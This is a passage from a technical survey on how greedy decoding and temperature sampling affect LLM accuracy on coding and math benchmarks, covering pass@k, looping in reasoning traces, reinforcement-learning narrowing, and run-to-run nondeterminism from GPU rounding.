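Of these studies, only *3DCodeBench* compares both accuracy and reasoning length at T = 0 and at higher temperatures on a code-writing task. The model receives a description or picture of an object and writes a program that builds it. The benchmark checks whether the program runs and how closely the result resembles the target. The study tested three Gemini 3 models (Pro, Flash and the smaller Flash Lite) at a high reasoning setting, with three runs at each of five temperatures from 0 to 2.

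For Pro and Flash, the scores at T = 0, 0.7 and 1 were within one standard deviation of each other on every measure. Flash Lite did best at T = 0.7. All three models did worst at T = 2.

Reasoning became much longer at T = 0 for the two Flash models and only slightly longer for Pro. Flash Lite generated about 63,000 reasoning tokens per task when given descriptions, and one pass over the 212 tasks cost about $20. At T = 0, the reasoning varied more from run to run than the final programs, which were nearly identical.

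Flash therefore reasoned for longer under greedy decoding without a measurable loss of accuracy. This can happen when the token budget is large enough for the model to finish anyway. Flash Lite would often have exceeded a budget of 32,000 tokens. The scoring is also less strict than unit tests, because an object that looks slightly wrong can still receive a good similarity score.

### Chat models lose very little

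Chen, Qi and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, using the 1,140 tasks of BigCodeBench. They ran each of their five models once with greedy decoding and once with the provider's default sampling settings. No score changed by more than 0.18 percentage points, or two tasks.

The greedy and sampled totals are closer than one might expect from chance alone. If a model had a 50% chance of success on 100 of the tasks, its sampled total would typically vary by about five tasks from run to run, but all five models moved by two tasks or fewer. On nearly every task, each model probably either always succeeds or always fails, whichever tokens it draws, so the decoding rule would have little effect on its total.

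The same paper reports a larger difference for its own system, PerfOrch, which scored 80.44% with greedy decoding and 79.30% with sampling. PerfOrch moves a task from one model to the next until a program passes the tests, and it also has models repair failed programs. Its score is therefore weak evidence of any single model's pass@1. The 1.14-point gap amounts to 13 tasks, with one run for each decoding method.

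Fang and colleagues had models write a program for an MBPP+ task (MBPP with more tests), summarise it in words, write a new program from their own summary, and repeat this for up to ten rounds or until a program failed. On average over 13 models and five runs, the models sustained 6.38 rounds with greedy decoding and 6.37 with sampling. Because a task ends at its first failure, even a slightly higher error rate per program would have lowered the sampled figure. But MBPP tasks are short, outputs were limited to 1,024 tokens, and the average combines reasoning and non-reasoning models.

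Other comparisons favour greedy decoding. *Verbal Process Supervision Elicits Better Coding Agents* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Large generally did better at T = 0 than at T = 1 on the harder subset of BigCodeBench. The models worked inside a multi-step agent system, so the result doesn't isolate the effect on a single attempt. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) reports that greedy decoding also beat sampling for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MBPP, with four sampled attempts per problem at T = 0.8. Very small models like this one may put more probability on bad tokens, which a high temperature makes more likely to be sampled.

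Earlier studies found similar results. Chen, Qi and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Song and colleagues, in which greedy decoding often beat a single sampled output on the tasks tested. On HumanEval, Liu and colleagues had found a gap of more than 11 points in favour of greedy decoding for one model and almost none for another.

*Entropy Regularization* also gives a reason to compare training methods using greedy decoding. Training can make a model more confident, which has much the same effect as lowering its temperature. If researchers test the original and trained models at T = 0.8, the trained model may score higher only because it samples as if at a lower temperature. Greedy scores don't have this problem, because temperature never changes which token is most likely.

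### Difficulty or trace length

Greedy decoding may not have reduced accuracy on BigCodeBench and MBPP because the tasks are easier than contest problems, or because the models in these comparisons wrote short answers. If difficulty alone were enough to make greedy decoding harmful, as the rounding argument from the theory section suggests, chat models should also lose accuracy under greedy decoding on contest problems.

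They don't seem to. In the results of Ivanova and colleagues, seven models that don't reason at length faced the same Python problems as the reasoning models. None of their scores changed by more than 1.6 points between T = 0.2 and T = 1. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved only about 27% of the problems at any temperature, so the set was certainly hard for it. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) included T = 0 and also used contest problems, from CodeContests. ChatGPT's programs passed a similar share of tests at all three temperatures tried. (The share of tests passed can hide a change in the number of fully correct programs, though.)

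Mathematics gives a similar contrast. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) measured how much five models, most of them ordinary chat models, gained on MATH-500 from writing out their steps before answering. Switching from greedy decoding to T = 0.7 changed this gain by −0.2 points against one baseline and −0.7 against another, and both 95% intervals included zero. Roush and colleagues measured much larger losses on reasoning models with budgets of about 32,000 tokens. Their problems were also harder, so this contrast alone can't show that the models or budgets caused the difference.

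Reasoning models also show no loss in accuracy when their reasoning is kept short. *LoOPSD* (2026) limited two Qwen3 models to 400 tokens of reasoning on GSM8K school mathematics problems and varied the temperature only for the reasoning.

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 42.4% | 43.0% | 41.6% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.9% | 73.6% | 75.9% | 73.9% |

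With such a tight limit, a looping trace uses no more tokens than an ordinary trace that gets cut off. The problems were also easy, so the experiment fits either explanation.

Trace length therefore seems to matter more than difficulty, but neither is enough to make greedy decoding less accurate. Qwen3-235B-Thinking reasons at length about hard problems, and temperature made little difference to its accuracy. The relevant difference between it and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is more likely how often each gets stuck in a loop. Hard problems would then matter indirectly, because they keep a model reasoning for longer and give it more chances to loop. The models also differ in size and training, and none of these comparisons varied trace length alone. One could test the explanation by running a model that can either reason or answer directly in both modes on the same contest problems, at T = 0 and T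 = 0.6. If loops are the cause, greedy decoding should lower the score only when the model reasons at length.

### A model that put off its answer

The largest gap in the opening table comes from a model that searches code instead of writing a solution. NS and colleagues trained SuperScout-7B to explore a software project and find the files relevant to a bug report. The model then writes a handoff, a short document that lists those files and other findings for a stronger model. On 450 held-out tasks, it found the right files at a rate of 0.110 with greedy decoding and 0.306 in a single attempt at T = 0.9.

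The rate is the product of how often the model wrote a handoff and how much of the right material an average handoff contained:

$$0.213 \times 0.517 = 0.110 \qquad\qquad 0.718 \times 0.426 = 0.306$$

The first product is for greedy decoding and the second is for sampling. Sampling made the model more than three times as likely to write a handoff, but the average handoff became about 18% less complete. If the quality had stayed at 0.517, the sampled rate would have been 0.371. On a separate set of 100 tasks, the model also became about three times as likely to commit to an answer, but quality fell by only 4%.

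Quality per handoff may be lower with sampling because the model also finished harder tasks, not because it searched less well. Greedy decoding produced handoffs for only a fifth of the tasks, probably the easier ones. Adding handoffs on harder tasks would lower the average even if the model did equally well with either method on the tasks it finished with both.

Under greedy decoding, SuperScout kept searching instead of settling on an answer, which is the opposite of early commitment. The mechanism that Pipis and colleagues described may explain this. SuperScout learned by imitating records of other systems' searches. Another search command is a plausible next step almost anywhere in such records, while the right moment to stop is harder to learn. If a model assigned slightly too much probability to searching at every step, greedy decoding would make it search every time. NS and colleagues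 did not test this explanation, and they measured how well the model found files, not whether code passed tests.

The same result may not hold for every coding agent. Roush and colleagues had Qwen3.5 models repair real software projects from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where a repair counts only if it passes the project's tests. They did not test greedy decoding there, but they did test P-less at T = 1, which is nearly greedy. The 9B model repaired 33 of 100 issues with P-less and 36 with top-p. On a different set of 50 issues, P-less and top-p tied on each of the two larger models, at 66% for one and 56% for the other. P-less did no clear harm to these agents, which, unlike SuperScout, had not gone through specialised imitation training.

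Decoding can also affect how well a model judges code. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 whether changes that should only tidy up a program had broken it. At T = 0, the model misclassified 17 of the 41 changes that altered the program's behaviour, substantially worse than at its default temperature. It recognised about 95% of the changes that stopped a program from compiling, about the same as at the default. The T = 0 result comes from one additional run, and the task is classification, so it offers little guidance on writing programs.

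### From fewer solution paths to wrong programs

The common claim is that greedy decoding makes a model consider fewer solution paths, so it settles on a wrong approach more often and pass@1 falls. None of these studies measures all three effects on code.

Roush and colleagues come closest to linking a decoding rule to a cause of failure, but the cause they measured is looping, and they give no greedy loop rate for code. Ivanova and colleagues measured pass@1 on code at several temperatures but did not examine which algorithms the models tried. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) varied the temperature from 0 to 1.2 and found that pass@k on code problems was higher at higher temperatures. We would expect this if a higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, but pass@k can rise even if the average attempt gets no better.

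To test the chain, researchers could first label the algorithm in each trace, as suggested earlier. They could then exclude overflows and, among the problems that a model fails with greedy decoding but often solves with sampling, count the greedy attempts that finished with a program built on the wrong algorithm. That count would probably be small for a model like Qwen3.6-27B, whose finished programs are nearly always correct.

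## Large-sample studies of single problems: temperature, pass@1 and pass@k

Researchers need a good estimate of P_q(T), the success rate on each problem, to find the problems that a model fails with greedy decoding but often solves with sampling. If the true rate is 30%, ten attempts, a large number for a benchmark run, give a standard error of about 14 percentage points. With 1,500 attempts, it falls to 1.2 points.

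Two teams have sampled a thousand or more attempts per problem at many temperatures. They found that changing the temperature can greatly affect how many problems a model solves at least once, even when its average score stays almost the same.

### Two models with the same pass@1

Suppose model A solves half of a benchmark's problems every time and never solves the others, while model B solves each problem in half of its attempts at it.

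| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Pass@4 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 75% | 93.75% | 99.6% |

B fails all four attempts with probability 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, so its pass@4 is 93.75%. Extra attempts don't help A because they repeat the result of the first. Greedy decoding makes any model behave like A, so its pass@k equals its pass@1 for every k.

With independent attempts at temperature T, pass@k is the average over the problems of

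$$1 - (1 - P_q(T))^k$$

For k above 1, this expression rises steeply when P_q(T) is small and flattens as P_q(T) approaches 1. For a given pass@1, which depends only on the average success rate, pass@k is therefore highest when all problems have the same rate and lowest when every rate is 0 or 1.

Diversity helps pass@k directly, because a later attempt can succeed where an earlier one failed. It helps pass@1 only if the more varied attempts are correct more often. If a higher temperature lowered B's success rate to 40% on every problem, its pass@1 would be lower than A's, but its pass@4 would still be 87%.

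### How success on one problem changes with temperature

Orly and colleagues made the most detailed measurements. They tested Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-OSS 20B on LiveCodeBench, MATH-500 and Hi-ToM, which has multiple-choice questions about what story characters believe about each other's beliefs. They typically sampled 1,500 answers per problem at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, and about 10,000 on the harder programming problems. Qwen3-8B alone generated more than 100 million programs.

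Nearly all the curves of P_q(T) had one of two shapes. Some started at 1 when T = 0 and fell as the temperature rose. Others started at 0, climbed to a single peak and then fell. At very high temperatures the output is close to random, and success becomes rare on every problem.

Greedy decoding solves every problem whose curve starts at 1 and no problem whose curve starts at 0. That gives an exact condition for when it beats sampling, without the rounding assumption from the theory section. Suppose greedy decoding solves a share g of the problems, and sampling has an average success rate of a on those problems and b on the rest. Greedy decoding has the higher pass@1 if

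$$g(1-a) > (1-g)\,b$$

With g = 0.5, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, both methods score 50%. If b rises to 0.2, sampling scores 55% and greedy decoding still scores 50%.

One group of problems raises b. Their curves start at 0 but peak at a temperature just above 0. Orly and colleagues describe them as typically easy problems on which a little randomness can move the model off a wrong greedy solution. A near tie between two tokens could cause this. Suppose their logits differ by 0.05 and only the less likely token can lead to a correct program. Greedy decoding always fails, but sampling at T = 0.1 picks the right token 38% of the time. Raising the temperature to 1 increases this only to 49%, while errors elsewhere in the program become more common.

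However, the researchers did not run the models at T = 0. The lowest temperature on LiveCodeBench was 0.1, and they inferred the starting points from the fact that a deterministic model either solves a problem or doesn't. The number of easy problems that greedy decoding fails to solve is therefore uncertain, although one greedy attempt per problem would settle it. Their curve-fitting method also allowed only one peak, so it could not have shown a second, though they report seeing no sign of one in the data.

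The results probably describe short answers rather than long reasoning traces. Orly and colleagues turned off the thinking mode of the Qwen3 models for MATH-500 and Hi-ToM, and had GPT-OSS begin directly with its final answer. Their description of these settings doesn't cover LiveCodeBench, but the computing time suggests that the answers there were short too. The whole study used about 14,000 GPU-hours. Even if all of that had gone to Qwen3-8B's 100 million programs, each would have had about half a second on one GPU. Generating a 10,000-token trace in that time would have required 20,000 tokens per second, more than the GPUs they used would normally manage.

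### Flat averages, different solved problems

The next table gives LiveCodeBench results at three of the temperatures. The percentages cover only problems that a model solved at least once in 1,000 attempts at its best temperature, so they are higher than ordinary benchmark scores.

| Model | Score | T = 0.1 | T = 0.6 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | pass@1 | 58.5% | 57.8% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | pass@512 | 75.4% | 93.0% | 95.5% |
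| Mistral 7B Instruct | pass@1 | 17.8% | 17.7% | 14.3% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | pass@512 | 37.3% | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | pass@1 | 34.4% | 39.6% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | pass@512 | 81.4% | 95.8% | 96.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | pass@1 | 1.1% | 5.1% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | pass@512 | 31.2% | 83.6% | 77.9% |

Raising the temperature from T = 0.1 to T = 1 hardly changes Qwen3-8B's pass@1 but raises its pass@512 by 20 points. At the lower temperature, it behaves more like model A. Pass@1 is often this stable across temperatures, but not always. GPT-OSS 20B's pass@1 is almost 6 points lower at the near-greedy setting, and Qwen3-0.6B loses most of its score there.

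Wu and colleagues had found a similar pattern a year earlier. They tested four Qwen3 models on five benchmarks, with 1,024 attempts per problem at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one greedy attempt. Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on each benchmark was nearly the same at every temperature. Most of the problems it could solve were easy at any temperature, and these dominated the average. The differences were in the hard problems, some of which the model solved a few times at one temperature and never at another.

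They then counted how many of 175 LiveCodeBench problems each model solved at least once, first at T = 0.6 and then with the samples from all temperatures pooled.

| Model | T = 0.6 (1,024 attempts) | All temperatures (12,289 attempts) | Extra problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32.6% | 40.0% | 13 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.0% | 40.0% | 7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.7% | 35.4% | 10 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.7% | 31.4% | 10 |

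The second column of results comes from twelve times as many attempts. If a model solved a problem on average once in 2,000 attempts at every temperature, it would have a 40% chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts and a 99.8% chance within 12,289. The problem would count as a success for mixed temperatures even though temperature made no difference.

Wu and colleagues checked for this by giving Qwen3-4B 13,312 attempts at each of 30 AIME problems, all at a single temperature. Once GPT-5 had removed correct answers with invalid reasoning, the attempts after the first 1,024 solved no additional problems. Using several temperatures solved two more. This is fair evidence for mathematics, but it covers one model and a small set of problems, none of them in code.

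Chance also explains some of the differences between temperatures. On one AIME problem, Qwen3-4B succeeded twice in 1,024 attempts at T = 0.7 and never at T = 0.9. If its true success rate had been 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, it would still have had about a 14% chance of failing every attempt at T = 0.9. Across many problems and twelve temperatures, some cases like this are bound to occur.

Wu and colleagues report using thinking mode only in a separate comparison with a model called Polaris. The scores suggest that it was off in the main experiment, where Qwen3-8B solved 32.6% of the LiveCodeBench problems in at least one of 1,024 attempts. In tests by Ivanova and colleagues, the same model solved about 50% of problems from nearly the same period in a single attempt when it reasoned at length.

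### Why mixing temperatures adds little

Orly and colleagues found that dividing attempts among several temperatures gave only a modest gain over making the same total number of attempts at a single temperature. Dividing them seems natural if a model solves different problems at different temperatures.

They first defined the hardness of a problem as the number of attempts that gives a success probability of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%:

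$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln(1-P)}$$

Here P is the success rate at the problem's best temperature. A success rate of 10% corresponds to a hardness of 9.5, and a rate of 1% to a hardness of 99.5.

Harder problems usually have a narrower range of good temperatures, where the model succeeds at least half as often as it does at the best temperature. But the range shrinks slowly. On MATH-500, a tenfold increase in hardness narrowed it by about 0.4 for Qwen3-8B and by only 0.05 for Mistral. So even fairly hard problems tend to have some good temperatures in common.

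Splitting the attempts between temperatures can also lower the chance of solving a problem. Suppose two problems have different best temperatures, and each has a success rate of 2% at its own best temperature, almost zero at the other's, and 1.5% at a temperature in between. With 100 attempts per problem, dividing them equally between the two best temperatures gives each problem 50 useful attempts and a 64% chance of being solved. Using the middle temperature for all 100 gives a 78% chance. When success rates are low, splitting is better only if the middle temperature's success rate is less than about half the best rate. At 0.8%, for example, the middle temperature would give a 55% chance.

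The best possible mix beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of k. Most of this advantage disappears if a single temperature can be chosen separately for each k. On LiveCodeBench, the best mix was never more than half a percentage point ahead of the best single temperature for the same k, up to k = 512. The largest gap was for Qwen3-8B, whose pass@2 rose from 64.3% to 64.8%. Spreading attempts evenly over all temperatures was worse than choosing one good temperature, partly because it wasted attempts on very high ones.

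### When the best temperature rises with k

The idea of using a higher temperature when sampling more attempts goes back to the 2021 Codex paper. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models did best at a temperature of about 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

If attempts are independent, the best sampling temperature for a single problem is the same for any number of attempts, as Jeong (2026) points out in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* The chance of at least one success always increases with P_q(T), the chance that a single attempt at problem q succeeds at temperature T, so the same temperature maximises both. The best temperature for a whole benchmark can therefore change with the number of attempts only because its problems respond differently to temperature. The usual explanation, that diversity helps more when there are more attempts, can't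 be true of a single problem.

The effect of a small temperature change on pass@k is the average over the problems of

$$k\,(1-P_q)^{k-1}\,\frac{dP_q}{dT}$$

The factor in front of the derivative is a weight, which equals 1 for every problem when k = 1. With k = 10, it is about 0.02 for a problem with a success rate of 50% and 6.3 for one with a rate of 5%. A model with ten attempts will almost certainly solve the easier problem, so small changes in its success rate hardly affect pass@10.

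Jeong proves that the best temperature for the benchmark never falls as k grows if two conditions hold:

- A rise in temperature has a proportional effect on the success rate that is at least as favourable for problems with low success rates as for those with high ones.
- Pass@k has a single peak as a function of temperature, for every k.

In one of his examples, half the problems are easy, with a success rate of 0.60 − 0.30T, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.25 + 0.15T, where T is the temperature, from 0 to 1. The best temperature for one attempt is 0, because raising it lowers the success rate on easy problems twice as much as it raises the rate on hard ones. The best temperature is still 0 for two attempts, but it rises to 0.32 for three and 0.67 for ten. As the number of attempts grows, it approaches 0.78, where both kinds of problem have the same success rate.

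The order can also reverse. In another example, 80% of the problems have a success rate of 0.2 + 0.6T and the other 20% have a rate of 0.7 − 0.6T. For one attempt, the best temperature is 1, which favours the larger group but lowers the smaller group's success rate to 10%, so those problems become the hard ones. With three attempts the best temperature falls to 0.72, and for very large k it approaches 0.42.

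The measurements by Orly and colleagues on LiveCodeBench show the familiar rise for two models and almost no movement for the other two.

| Model | Best T for k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Small temperature differences in the table matter little because neighbouring temperatures give almost the same score. But an evaluator who used Qwen3-8B's best temperature for pass@1 to measure pass@512 would get 75.4% instead of 95.6%. The reverse mistake matters much less, because the model's pass@1 at T = 1.2 is only 1.4 points below its best.

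### Does reinforcement learning narrow the range of solutions?

The models that showed these large gains in pass@k gave mostly short answers. Reasoning models have usually been trained further with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, and this may make their attempts more alike.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning, mostly at T = 0.6. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. In one of the team's training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The trained models solved more problems on nearly every attempt, but there were also more problems that they never solved.

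The results for code followed the same trend. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and the reasoning model DeepCoder-14B on LiveCodeBench only. The starting models had already been trained beyond the raw language model stage. DeepCoder, for instance, began as a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Distillation had the opposite effect in a mathematics experiment, where a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces solved more problems than the original model at every k.

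The researchers raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as uncertain as the original model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the original's, so sharper token probabilities can't fully explain the trained model's loss of variety.

Some critics argue that the original models reach correct answers by guessing. According to Wu and colleagues, Wen and colleagues found that many of the original models' correct mathematics answers that came only after many attempts rested on invalid reasoning, and that the trained models stayed ahead once a filter removed these. This objection is weaker for code, since a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Wu and colleagues also compared Qwen3-4B with Polaris, a version with more reinforcement learning, on AIME problems in thinking mode. With up to 128 attempts, the original never caught up at a single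 temperature, but it matched Polaris when they used several temperatures.

The outcome may also depend on the training method. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) cites evidence that training occasionally produces correct solutions beyond the original model's reach, and proposes a two-stage account that allows for both narrowing and expansion. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that standard training has no correct trace to reward when all of the model's attempts at a problem fail, and argues that a suitable curriculum can overcome this problem.

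Researchers also dispute whether better sampling from the original model could replace the training. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that sharpening the probabilities of whole texts beat low-temperature sampling only when the model was already reasonably well suited to the task.

Zeng and colleagues (2026) extended the question to agents in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*. They compared 14 pairs of models before and after all post-training, which may include more than reinforcement learning, on three sets of tool-use tasks. The clearest example is Gemma 4 31B on WebShop, a simulated online shop, with 128 attempts per task.

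| Result over 128 attempts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Always succeeded | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Sometimes succeeded | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never succeeded | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Training moved the model most of the way from B to A. By the researchers' measure, it reduced the benefit of repeated attempts in 36 of 42 combinations of model and benchmark. However, only the original models had extra help with the format of tool calls, because that help lowered the trained models' scores. Thinking mode was off in the main comparison.

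### What narrowing would mean for greedy decoding

If training pushes success rates towards 0 and 1, greedy decoding and sampling should agree more often. When a model succeeds in all 128 sampled attempts at a task, or fails in all of them, greedy decoding will probably give the same result. In the WebShop example, the choice of decoding rule could easily have changed the result on 88% of the tasks before training but on only 30% afterwards.

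*Steepest Paths First* (2026) directly measures the effect of only one component of the change that reinforcement learning made to a model. On 512 held-out problems, this component raised accuracy at T = 1 by 13.5 points, to 56.3%, and greedy accuracy by 4.7 points, to about 55.9%. This nearly closed the gap between them, which had been more than 8 points in favor of greedy decoding before training.

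A higher temperature may also improve pass@k less after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026), raising the temperature improved pass@k for Qwen3-4B Instruct but lowered it for Qwen3-4B Thinking, which had more of this training. The 20-point rise in pass@512 for Qwen3-8B is therefore a poor guide to how much a model with long traces would gain.

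In the tests by Ivanova and colleagues, temperature affected pass@1 less for Qwen3-235B-Thinking than for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a distilled model. Narrowing could help explain this difference, as could looping. Loops limit how far narrowing can close the gap between greedy decoding and sampling, because even a model that solves a problem in nearly every sampled attempt can fail it with greedy decoding if the greedy trace enters a loop.

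## Repeated-run studies: how much a single greedy or sampled score can be trusted

Greedy scores often change between runs, and even a score that repeats exactly can be a poor estimate of how well a model performs. Few evaluators can run thousands of attempts per problem, so most run a benchmark once or a few times. The main argument for greedy decoding is that one run is then enough, because without random draws the score should be the same every time. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that evaluations and software tests routinely rely on this assumption.

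### How a rounding difference changes a whole trace

Computers round numbers to a limited precision as they add them, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

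A GPU computes every logit from many such sums, which it splits up and processes in parallel. The split depends partly on the batch, the group of requests processed together. *Detent* (2026) explains that the software chooses its kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, according to the batch, and the kernels determine how the numbers are grouped and added. A different type or number of GPUs can also change the order of addition. The logits therefore differ slightly from one set-up to another.

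The rounding difference usually doesn't change which token greedy decoding picks, because the top token is well ahead. But Yuan and colleagues show a case where the model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one set-up, and "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in another. Greedy decoding therefore picked "know" in the first and "have" in the second. After that, the model was continuing two different texts, so its logits could differ by much more than a rounding error. One trace might then try a different algorithm, or enter a loop that the other avoids.

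A larger batch doesn't necessarily make greedy output more likely to change. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-8B answered one prompt with greedy decoding, first alone and then in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies. Only the output from the batch of 8 differed from the output from the single run, starting at token 58.

### How much greedy scores vary

Yuan and colleagues ran two reasoning models and two chat models with greedy decoding in twelve set-ups, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). The table gives the standard deviation of each model's BF16 accuracy across the set-ups, in percentage points. The last column gives the standard deviation of output length for each problem, averaged over problems.

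| Model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench, easy | Medium | Hard | Length on medium problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 1.67 | 2.28 | 1.19 | 8,893 tokens |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 2.31 | 2.08 | 2.15 | 8,241 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.79 | 1.44 | 0.40 | 26 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 60 tokens |

The reasoning models varied more than the chat models on every benchmark, and the difference in length is very large. Rounding changed the chat models' text almost as often, with outputs diverging on at least 95% of the hard programming problems, typically within the first 60 tokens. But a changed token has far less effect in an answer of a few hundred tokens than in a trace of 20,000.

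Loops could explain much of the variation in length, although Yuan and colleagues don't report how often they occurred. If eleven traces ended at 8,000 tokens and one looped until the limit of 32,768, the standard deviation would be about 7,150 tokens. The variation also makes a single greedy run an unreliable measure of trace length. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's length on an AIME problem had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. If rounding affects each problem independently, the standard deviation of its mean length over the 30 problems would be at least about 1,700 tokens.

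Accuracy on code varied less, partly because LiveCodeBench has more problems. On the medium problems, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored between 27.2% and 32.0% in six set-ups with A100 GPUs. That range is still wide enough to mask a real difference of a few points between decoding rules or produce a false one.

Fewer results change between runs on easy problems, even in thinking mode. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports running four models twice on 6,596 versions of school mathematics questions, with greedy decoding and identical settings. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the results changed, about equally often from correct to incorrect as the reverse, so average accuracy hardly moved. For Qwen3-8B, 1.7% of results changed with thinking mode on and 2.2% with it off.

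### The price of exact repetition

The simplest remedy is a more precise number format. When Yuan and colleagues ran models in FP32, which uses 32 bits, the standard deviation of accuracy was at most 0.8 points for every model and benchmark. But FP32 takes about twice as much memory and time as BF16. Their method, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It was about as repeatable as FP32 and used 34% less memory.

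Another approach is to keep the order of addition fixed by using batch-invariant kernels, which *CoRun* (2026) defines as kernels that give a request the same output whatever other requests share its batch. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* popularised this approach and notes that commercial services still don't give repeatable answers at temperature 0. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the original kernels caused a 61.5% slowdown, which SGLang reduced to an average of about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, the whole system's throughput fell by 56%.

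Later methods add much less running time. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the batch shape constant and leaves the fast kernels unchanged. It increased running time by 5.4% to 6.9%, while vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubled it.

SGLang lets users set a seed, the number that starts the random number generator, for each request, so sampled runs can be repeated exactly, as greedy ones can. Repeatability is therefore no longer a reason to prefer greedy decoding, at least for evaluators who run the model themselves.

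It also doesn't make a score more representative. In FP32, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored exactly 43.3% on AIME 2024 in all six A100 set-ups, but these six runs contain little more information than one. With 64 sampled attempts per problem at T = 0.7, its average was about 54%. The less stable BF16 runs happen to give a better comparison, because they followed several different greedy paths:

| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16, six set-ups | Greedy average | Sampled average |
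|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 45.6% | 54.9% |
| MATH-500 | 86.7% | 90.7% |

Greedy decoding scores about nine points lower than sampling on AIME, and it scores lower in all six set-ups. Looping is a likely cause, since this model often looped on AIME problems in tests by Pipis and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues did not run the same comparison on LiveCodeBench.

### How much sampled scores vary

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models on mathematics problems with 20 seeds each, at T = 0.8 and top-p 0.9. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds. The 15-point figure looks too high, because independent attempts at the 30 problems of AIME 2024 should give a standard deviation of at most 9.1 points. In their final table, most models have standard deviations between 3 and 7 points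 on this benchmark.

The figure there for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is 6.3 points. Its greedy score varied by 9.15 points across the twelve set-ups that Yuan and colleagues tested, and by 5.4 points across the six with A100 GPUs. On this small benchmark, a greedy score from unknown hardware is therefore about as uncertain as a sampled score from an unknown seed.

Between T = 0 and T = 1, higher temperatures tended to give better accuracy but more variation between runs. Changing the temperature could move a model's average by up to 15 points. Even after averaging over seeds, the same model's score differed by up to 8 points across five computing clusters. Two evaluation packages gave the same score for one model, but 22.2% and 17.7% for another.

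This much variation can make a training method look successful when it isn't. The OpenRS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points over a distilled DeepSeek model. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested both on AIME 2024 over ten seeds and measured 31.3% for the best OpenRS model (standard deviation 7.7 points) and 28.7% for the DeepSeek model (4.8 points). They recommend at least ten seeds for benchmarks this small.

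Ten runs may still be too few for a precise estimate. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran DeepSeek's distilled models 64 times on AIME 2024. Single runs of the 1.5B model scored between 20.0% and 43.3%, and those of the 7B model between 36.7% and 70.0%. A single run of the 7B model could therefore score below one of the 1.5B model, even though the 7B model averaged 54.4% and the 1.5B model 31.2%. When the researchers repeated all 64 runs, no model's average changed by more than 1.4 points.

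They also give a formula for the number of runs needed to estimate a model's average to within a margin ε:

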